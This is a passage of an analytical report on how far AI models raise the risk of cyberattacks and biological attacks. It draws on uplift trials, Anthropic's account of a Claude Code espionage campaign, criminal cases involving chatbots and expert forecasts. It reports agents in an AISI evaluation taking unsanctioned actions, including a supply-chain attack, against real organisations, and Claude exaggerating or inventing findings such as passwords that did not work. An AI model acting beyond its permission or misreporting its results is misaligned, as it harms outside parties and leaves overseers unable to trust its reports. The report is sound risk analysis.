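The agent succeeds far less often than the team, but if failures cost nothing extra, its successes are 22 times cheaper, at $1,000 each instead of $22,222. At that cost, a criminal could profit from attacking firms that will pay only $5,000. Small firms could therefore become worthwhile targets even if attacks become no more sophisticated. The last row shows that defenders can reverse the result by making failure expensive, for instance by detecting an attack and forcing the attacker to start again with new equipment.

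The DeepMind researchers tested their approach on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 unpublished challenges. The model solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. That conclusion is now old. The paper also mostly reports success rates and infers potential savings from them, so its cost data is weaker than its argument for measuring cost.

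### An espionage campaign with few people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's model, Claude, write programs and run commands. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had directed the tool at about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

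Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked on stolen data for two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If the account is accurate, it is strong evidence that agents' abilities in simulated networks carry over to real ones, including some whose owners can afford good security.

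The 80% to 90% figure doesn't measure how much of the difficulty AI removed. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also reports at least four points at which someone had to check Claude's output. These checks were necessary because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Klein estimated that without Claude, the work would have taken a team of about ten people.

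Outside experts complained they could not check Anthropic's account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others search their own systems for the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same objection. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and other partners.

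Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's closely monitored model, and suggested that it may have wanted to be noticed. If so, the campaign may be a poor guide to how such groups normally work. None of these experts gave a reason to doubt that the intrusions happened. Their doubts make the size of Claude's contribution uncertain, because the estimates of it come from Anthropic.

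### Flaws that owners have confirmed

Claude's invented findings show why a count of the flaws a model reports means little until someone checks them. The people who maintain the software are usually the best judges. Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, normally only after the company's own staff have confirmed the report. In 2025, an AI tool from the start-up XBOW topped the leaderboard at HackerOne, which runs such programmes, according to CyberScoop. The exercise on AISI's platform is similar evidence on a smaller scale, since the engineers responsible for the system decided the findings were worth fixing.

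The claims for Mythos Preview are much larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview is unique, but both models could still be dangerous. Benchmark scores also can't show which model finds more flaws in real software. A fair comparison would give both models the same programs and budget, and count the flaws that maintainers confirmed.

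A confirmed flaw gives an attacker an opportunity, but it may be hard to exploit, or an ordinary scanning tool might have found it too. Finding it can also make the software safer if the maintainers fix it before attackers exploit it. A model can therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on who uses it first and how quickly users install the fix. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

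### Tests that affected outsiders

Some of the most direct evidence of transfer came from an accident during a routine cyber evaluation at AISI. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI was running the agents with open internet access and some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

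In October, AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on software or a supplier that others depend on. AISI had also tested for this behaviour in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Nobody had set up the outside organisations as an exercise or planted weaknesses in their systems for a model to find. The incident therefore shows that agents can act against real targets, which a test on a simulated network can't show. It is weaker evidence about how often agents would succeed, because an attempt is not a successful intrusion. AISI had also switched off some of the filters, so the incident is a poor guide to how the same models behave when the public uses them.

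The incident also doesn't fit the usual account of misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause harm on purpose. AISI's staff did not intend any harm. A criminal who loses access to a model may attack in some other way, but without the agents nobody would have acted against these people and organisations at all, so all harm of this kind counts as added by the model.

### What attackers could do without AI

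An attacker who breaks into a network with AI might also have succeeded without it. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers already use, and a state-sponsored group can employ skilled people. If Klein's estimate is right, about ten of them could have run the same campaign without Claude. The added harm would then depend on what the group did with the labour it saved. Claude could have added many victims if the people it freed up ran more campaigns, but it may only have saved the group money if they had no other work to do.

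Unskilled attackers have fewer alternatives. They have long used programs written by others, but were stuck when no suitable program existed. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots change this in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Their randomised trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, gave 157 people three chains of attack tasks. Half could use AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

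Most of the differences in whole-chain completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with more technical experience. If novices made up half of participants, the margin of error on their gain would be roughly 20 points either way. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so the trial provided little evidence about uplift on those.

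AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers think it gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Because it covers only those who finished, it would understate the time saved if AI enabled some slower people to finish. Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI got at least one, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

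Newer tools had already surpassed these results by the time RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The prompts for Claude Code contained no meaningful knowledge of computer security, and people intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

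On the harder challenges, this suggests an uplift of close to 100 percentage points for a novice who can operate such an agent. This is an inference, because the researchers ran Claude Code themselves instead of asking novices to. Some novices might fail to install it or to notice when it had stopped working. One model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left behind, so the recorded times and costs may be lower than a fresh start would require. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A new trial could separate the two by giving some novices a current chatbot and others an agent running the same model.

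As recently as February 2026, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) argued for studying people and AI together because security work remained difficult to automate fully. That may still be true of defended networks, but it is no longer true of RAND's challenges.

Hacking competitions offer larger samples but a less reliable comparison. At one event on the training platform Hack The Box, 87 of 120 teams with AI agents (about 73%) completed at least one challenge, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams (about 46%). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those that used agents may have been better to begin with.

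A later competition shows that this is a real possibility. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, and that most of the agents were used by the people who least needed help.

### Whether attacks have become more common or more harmful

Anthropic's reports on misuse show what some attackers use Claude for, but not whether attacks have increased. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the most common use was for offensive tools such as malware, by 67.3% of the accounts. Anthropic found that the more dangerous users now stood out for their orchestration, meaning how well they organised AI to do the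 work, rather than for their technical skill.

The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and more capable attackers may be better at avoiding detection. It also can't show what the users would have done without Claude. Someone who asked Claude for malware might otherwise have bought some, written it more slowly or given up, and Claude would have made the difference between an attack and no attack only in the last case.

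The same problem affects a broader claim in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). CyberScoop summarises the report as finding that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The report covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, including an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. According to WDBO, Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A few such cases can show that a lone criminal can now do what once took a state's resources, but not how many criminals do so or how much money their victims lose.

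To measure that, researchers would need figures on successful intrusions and losses across many companies, with some record of whether the attackers used AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. Even with such data, a rise in attacks could have other causes, such as higher ransom payments. Researchers could look for a sharper rise after a more capable model was released, or after open-weight models gained similar abilities. AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

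They would also have to account for better defences. Sperisen and colleagues note that testing only attacks leaves out how AI helps defenders. If attackers raised their attempts from 1,000 to 3,000 while defenders used AI to cut the success rate from 10% to 5%, successful attacks would rise from 100 to 150. The number of attempts alone would overstate the increase in harm, and the lower success rate alone would wrongly imply that harm had not increased.

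## Past weapons programmes and recent criminal cases

Case histories mostly concern people who wanted to hurt others or who worked on real weapons, whereas the volunteers in uplift trials don't want to hurt anyone. There are few such cases and none has a control group, but they can show what stopped the people who failed and whether those people lacked information.

### The Nth Country Experiment

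In the early 1960s, US officials worried about which countries would build nuclear weapons next, and analysts called the unknown newcomer the "Nth country". From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California tested whether someone could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, reconstructed the experiment from heavily censored records.

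Three physicists who had recently finished their PhDs took part, though one left before the end. They could read any public source and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions couldn't reveal that the physicists were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The physicists had chosen the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, so a government that wanted results quickly might have finished sooner.

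Nobody built the weapon, but one of the physicists recalled that James Frank, an experienced designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, however, two critics wrote that the laboratory's own detailed calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' results. Censors have removed most of this critique, so outsiders can't tell how serious the errors were.

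The report attracted wide attention in 2003. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes it as an official study according to which essentially no secrets were left in nuclear weapons design. That is fair for people who, like the three physicists, can find, combine and understand published work. But when officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the experiment can't show what an untrained person could have done with the same library.

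It also did not test the most expensive part of the work, making the plutonium. An appendix to the report estimated that a plant for this would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The design took about three person-years. If the plant employed 300 people, a chatbot that produced the design in an afternoon would have saved the equivalent of about 1% of the plant's labour for one year. In any case, the country could have worked on the design while building the plant. The Archive still considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier.

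In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that the main barrier to making biological weapons is expertise. She thinks officials misapply what they know about nuclear weapons, which are hard to make because the material is hard to get. They assume that biological weapons must be easy to make because the materials and equipment are sold for ordinary research.

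### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attempt by a private group to make biological weapons, by the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, supports part of her argument. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the programme from interviews with key members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the findings.

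Between 1990 and 1993, the cult repeatedly released what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax, and apparently made nobody ill. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. He calls the failure "over determined", because several other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even with a harmful strain. Perfect advice about any one of these obstacles would therefore have left its chance of success very low.

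The cult did better with chemistry. In 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer. It had also killed people with sarin before that attack. At the launch of the study, Danzig explained the contrast by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, written advice helps a chemist more than it helps a biologist.

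Better advice could have prevented some of the cult's mistakes. Its biology chief knew viruses rather than bacteria, and a bacteriologist could have told him that his product was harmless. But the cult released one product even though animals tested with it had stayed healthy, as had members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span and little patience for technical problems, whose members also looked into earthquake machines. The cult might have ignored a chatbot's warning too.

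The cult also had problems that no adviser could have solved. It avoided ordinary suppliers for fear that police would trace the purchase. When police arrested three of its leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed.

Advice might have made the most difference to the sarin attack. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that the cult hadn't worked out how to release the agent effectively. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory work. Most tests of models focus on the laboratory. If better planning would have killed many more people on the subway, those tests could miss the most harmful help a model could give, which would be helping a group that already had a working weapon plan its attack.

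### The case for tacit knowledge

Aum's members were mostly amateurs at weapons work, but professionals have also failed with good instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute sent samples and extensive protocols for an anthrax weapon to a production site in Kazakhstan. The staff there couldn't make the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole effort took five.

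In the interview with Hear This Idea, she says that leading Soviet smallpox researchers also needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues to train them. American scientists, who started without such colleagues, told her it had taken them about two decades. She adds that a former Soviet weapons scientist at first said terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon, then changed his mind when she asked him to go through each stage.

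Her explanation is that protocols contain only the knowledge their authors can put into words. Some skills are so habitual that people don't realise they have them. Other knowledge is shared across a team and is lost when the team breaks up. A chatbot can offer more instructions, but a novice can't tell when they are wrong, and even correct ones need adapting to local equipment and conditions. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University also says this unwritten knowledge mattered in past programmes, and thinks AI's contribution to biological weapons "remains distant".

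The Soviet case is strong evidence that documents alone weren't enough for that job. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the visiting designers could do at least two things that a document can't: answer questions and show people what to do. A model can also answer questions, and we can't tell from the case which kind of help the staff in Kazakhstan needed more.

### The case against

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think that what people call tacit knowledge is made up of smaller abilities, many of which a model can describe in words. They questioned three models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. This tested only the models, with experts asking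 the questions, so it doesn't show whether a novice could have followed the guidance.

Brent and McKelvey's other main evidence is the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from the internet and kept notes on the problems he had to solve. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, they consider his chemical work more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses.

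Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work from written sources. But the work was chemical, and Danzig's distinction suggests that biology may be harder to learn this way. The case also weakens the argument that AI is the deciding factor. A model might have saved Breivik time, but he succeeded without one, more than a decade before chatbots were common.

SecureBio, which builds some of the tests on which models outscore virologists, joined the dispute in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, say that critics group easy skills with hard ones and so make a single barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn:

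| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement on the hardest problems is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to harm requires only foundational laboratory skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms. The figures are evidence that many people can learn the skills, but most of those people presumably had teachers and a working laboratory,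 which a novice acting in secret wouldn't have.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of this dispute is about how much practical skill a person can gain from words, a factual question that the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to testing. More than half of the people in its control arm, who had no instruction in technique, grew cells, which supports SecureBio's view that people can pick up basic skills quickly. But only 12% produced the harmless virus, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that basic skills aren't enough to make a finished product.

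Both sides can also use the later finding that many participants with models failed at one task because they made a wrong choice, rather than because they lacked manual skill. A better model could have corrected the choice in words, as Brent and McKelvey would predict. But the participants didn't notice that the advice was bad, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict.

They also disagree about whether any dangerous route avoids the skills that take years to learn. SecureBio says one does. This is hard for outsiders to check because a convincing public demonstration would itself be dangerous.

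Much of the remaining disagreement is about who the attacker is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a state or group that wants a usable weapon, which means producing an agent in quantity, keeping it stable and delivering it. She criticises other analysts for stopping at the first stage. Jia and colleagues are concerned with a person who manages to produce a pathogen at all, and Brent and McKelvey with a motivated individual who has no formal training. A lone amateur might be able to make a small amount of something dangerous and still fall far short of what the Soviet factories were attempting, in which case both sides would be right about the attacker they consider. How much harm the amateur could do would then depend on the agent, and the history of state programmes offers little evidence about that.

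Attackers also differ in their access to equipment. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes an article by Brent, McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who acknowledge that some people can't get into the right laboratories but say that such barriers "are falling apart".

Neither position by itself implies that a model gives a large uplift. A model adds little if novices can learn the necessary skills in a few weeks from videos and textbooks, though the danger is then greater than critics think. It also adds little if the skills can't be put into words at all. A model would help most with knowledge that experts could put into words but usually don't, or that is hard to find, which Jia and colleagues call "weak" tacit knowledge. For judging AI, how much of the difficulty comes from weak tacit knowledge matters more than whether tacit knowledge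 in general is a barrier, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

In recent criminal cases, police have recovered suspects' conversations with chatbots. These cases involve guns, fireworks and crude explosives, so they provide no direct evidence about biology, but they show what some violent people ask chatbots.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's special forces, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* (CBS News) reports that he asked how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identification. According to Fortune (2025), he also asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill,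 said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device" (MPR News, 2025).

A search engine could have answered most of these questions, and Livelsberger had years of military training. According to Fortune, the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, though McMahill thought Livelsberger had planned something worse. Nothing made public shows that the chatbot changed the result. It may have saved Livelsberger time, which could have mattered because he asked his questions on 27 December, five days before the explosion. *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (Atkinson, 2025) found experts divided on whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern.

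Federal authorities said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had similarly used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. They also charged a second man with supplying chemicals to him. Breivik's case shows that amateurs could find such information online long before chatbots, and the supplier may have mattered more than the program.

Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT since March 2024. Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that he asked about weapons, the busiest time at the student union, and how the country would react to a shooting there. The state's attorney general said prosecutors believed the chatbot had advised him on his choice of gun and ammunition and on when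 and where he would find the most people. OpenAI denied responsibility, according to AP's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2 Florida students used ChatGPT* (2026).

Ikner was a student there and could have learned when the building was busy by walking past it. Information about common guns is also easy to find. If the chatbot changed what happened, it more likely did so through its relationship with him than through the facts it gave him. He had repeatedly told it about suicidal thoughts, and a person who heard the same things might have called for help.

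AP also describes the case of Hisham Abugharbieh, whom prosecutors charged with murdering two doctoral students at the University of South Florida in April 2026. In the days before the students disappeared, he asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body in a dumpster and about keeping a gun at home without a licence. The chatbot replied that one of his questions sounded dangerous. The answers don't seem to have given him any ability he lacked, and the questions gave prosecutors evidence against him.

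A case from Massachusetts had even less to do with information. Tsui and Riess (2026), in *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*, report officials' account that the suspect had ChatGPT write "fantasy stories" about killing his family, which a search engine can't do. Comparing only the facts that a chatbot and a search engine provide would miss any effect the stories had on his intentions. One case can't show whether they encouraged him, made no difference or even delayed him.

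In early 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged her account the year before but had not told the police. The failure led to a series of lawsuits, according to Futurism's *Double Murder Suspect Asked ChatGPT How to Hide Body in Dumpster*. A chatbot company that notices a dangerous user and acts could prevent an attack that the same person might have carried out using books and websites instead. In December 2026, a coalition of US prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to strengthen their safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

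No known case so far clearly shows a chatbot giving an attacker knowledge they could not have obtained otherwise. But these are also the cases where we would least expect to see that, because guns and fireworks need little expertise. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code is much better evidence of AI doing work that would otherwise have required skilled people.

### Cases that never enter the record

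Counting such cases can't show whether chatbots make attacks more common. Suppose 100 people commit serious attacks in a year, and 60% of people their age use a chatbot. Even if chatbots had no effect, police would find a chat history for about 60 of them. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare attackers with similar people who didn't attack, or compare the number of attacks with the number expected without chatbots.

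Police also mostly learn about people who went through with their plans. Court files don't include people who asked a chatbot for help, were refused and gave up, or people who followed its bad advice and ended up with a useless device. The files therefore understate both the benefit of safeguards and how often the advice fails.

The number of people who tried is also unknown for the older cases. Two successes among amateurs would be a success rate of 50% if four tried, or 0.5% if 400 did. Breivik's bomb shows that someone like him could succeed, but not that success was likely.

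Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme could easily have gone unrecorded too. The authorities didn't notice the cult's releases in 1990. In 1993, neighbours complained about a smell from one of its buildings, and police collected samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Investigators were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had hurt people, and members apparently gave no detailed account of the biological programme until Danzig and colleagues interviewed them. If the cult had broken up in 1994, historians might know nothing about its biological work. A less talkative group may have failed in the same way without anyone finding out.

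Deterrence is just as hard to observe. According to Transformer, American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Most trained biologists don't want to kill anyone, but the few who do might hold back because they expect to fail or because they fear arrest, and the record of attacks would look the same either way. A model that makes success seem more likely could therefore tempt people who already have the skills, and tests of novices would not detect this effect.

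AI companies have some of the missing information, since they can count the requests they refuse and the accounts they close. But they can't see whether a refused user gave up, bought a book or switched to a model running on a home computer. The GNET research network notes that laboratory work and equipment purchases still leave traces that investigators know how to look for. Someone who only reads and asks questions leaves far fewer traces, so we know least about the people who used a model and never got as far as buying anything.

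## Forecasts of how much added capability raises the risk

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how much a model raises the risk of a catastrophic one. No deliberate release has ever started an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a review that found nine deaths from biological attacks by terrorists from 1970 to 2019.

Suppose AI raised the chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. The chance of a decade without one would fall only from 97% to 86%, and even at the higher rate there would be a 22% chance of a century without one. Nobody can wait that long for data, so any estimate of how much harm follows when people become more capable depends on judgement. Researchers can at least collect judgements systematically, by asking many people for numerical forecasts in advance and checking those that can be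 checked.

### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey about the 2025 laboratory trial. Before the results were known, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) each predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

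| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The median forecaster overestimated the control arm's result by about 5 percentage points and that of the group with models by about 22. Chance could explain the smaller error but not the larger one. The control arm's result of 6.6% among 76 people is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 15%, and the corresponding range for the group with models is about 1% to 13%. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% for the group with models is slightly above that range.

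The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how many novices would succeed without a model. They expected 30%, more than four times the actual rate, but their forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by only 1.3. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard their own techniques are for a beginner, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of habitual skills would predict.

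The ranking of the three groups is less certain than it looks in the table. Parry and colleagues call it robust because it stayed the same in more than 75% of the random resamples they drew from their forecasters. There is still a fair chance that another set of virologists and superforecasters would have produced a different order.

### Why fivefold uplift need not mean fivefold risk

The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

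Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had seen one another's estimates by then, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about outbreaks.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical future trials. If 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the control arm, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if there were no uplift. The estimated risk is therefore roughly twice as high with fivefold uplift as with none. If half of the people with models succeeded, the median estimate would be 1.3%.

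These answers lie close to a straight line. A risk of 0.2%, plus 0.02% for every percentage point of novices who succeed, gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. On this reading, when 5% of novices succeed, they account for 0.1%, only a third of the risk. The other 0.2% comes from laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists, and wouldn't change if novices became more capable. If five times as many novices succeeded, their contribution would rise to 0.5% and the total to 0.7%. Nobody asked the forecasters to divide the risk this way, but it would explain their answers.

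The risk from novices might also rise by less than the trial's ratio. Volunteers work in an equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker has to find one and avoid the police. Attackers also give up. Righetti estimates that among people who spend at least a month trying to make a biological weapon, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. A model that helped only the most patient would change the total very little. The risk could instead rise by more than the trial's ratio if a better chance of success tempted more people to try.

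### A warning sign that had already appeared

An earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. Several of the 13 capabilities in the survey raised the estimate by about as much.

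Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. A second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met too. The survey also asked about AI that would enable 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but no published trial has shown an effect close to either.

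Someone who expects a capability after 2030 and is asked to imagine it in early 2026 may also imagine that AI in general is advancing much faster than they thought. Their higher estimate would then include whatever else such fast progress might bring, as well as the effect of a model that answers virology questions well. The forecasts therefore don't show that the risk became five times higher in April 2025.

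The experts' other answers add to the doubt. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 1.5% for a high score on a written test, even though the test score can hardly be more dangerous. When the institute surveyed forecasters for the laboratory trial, after o3 had met the virology condition, their median was still 0.3%. That survey used a different panel and a slightly different definition of an outbreak, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that forecasters had moved to 1.5%.

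The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that the leading models had closed weights and protection against users who try to bypass their refusals, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. If somebody released an equally capable model with open weights, most of the protection would have to come from screening DNA orders.

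### Adding up different kinds of attacker

Forecasters who give a single number for the risk have to weigh many things in their heads at once. A simple model makes some of them explicit. For each type of actor *i*, let *Nᵢ* be the number of people who intend an attack and try it, *pᵢ* their chance of success, and *Hᵢ* the harm if they succeed. The expected harm is then

R = Σ *Nᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *Hᵢ*

*Who Should We Fear More*, by Sandberg and Nelson, applies the same idea to a continuous range of actors. The number of actors falls steeply as their power increases, following a power law, while the chance of passing each step of an attack rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The most likely perpetrator therefore depends on which of these two effects is larger. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that weak actors pass each step 10% of the time and strong ones 90%. For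 each success by a strong actor, the weak actors together would on average have 1.4 successes if the attack has three steps, but only 0.15 if it has four.

The sum also shows why the ratio from an uplift trial can mislead. The table below uses only invented numbers and assumes that every successful attack kills 100,000 people.

| Who tries in a century | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Added successes | Added deaths |
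|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 0.001% | 0.005% | 5 | 0.04 | 4,000 |
| 10 experts | 5% | 6% | 1.2 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 novices instead of 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 5 | 0.40 | 40,000 |

The model makes each novice five times as likely to succeed and each expert only 1.2 times as likely, but with 1,000 novices, the help to experts adds more than twice as many deaths as the help to novices. If the model helped only the novices, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.51 to 0.55, or 8%. With 10,000 novices, the help to novices adds four times as many deaths as the help to experts. With 2,500, the two add the same number of deaths.

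### A model with real estimates in it

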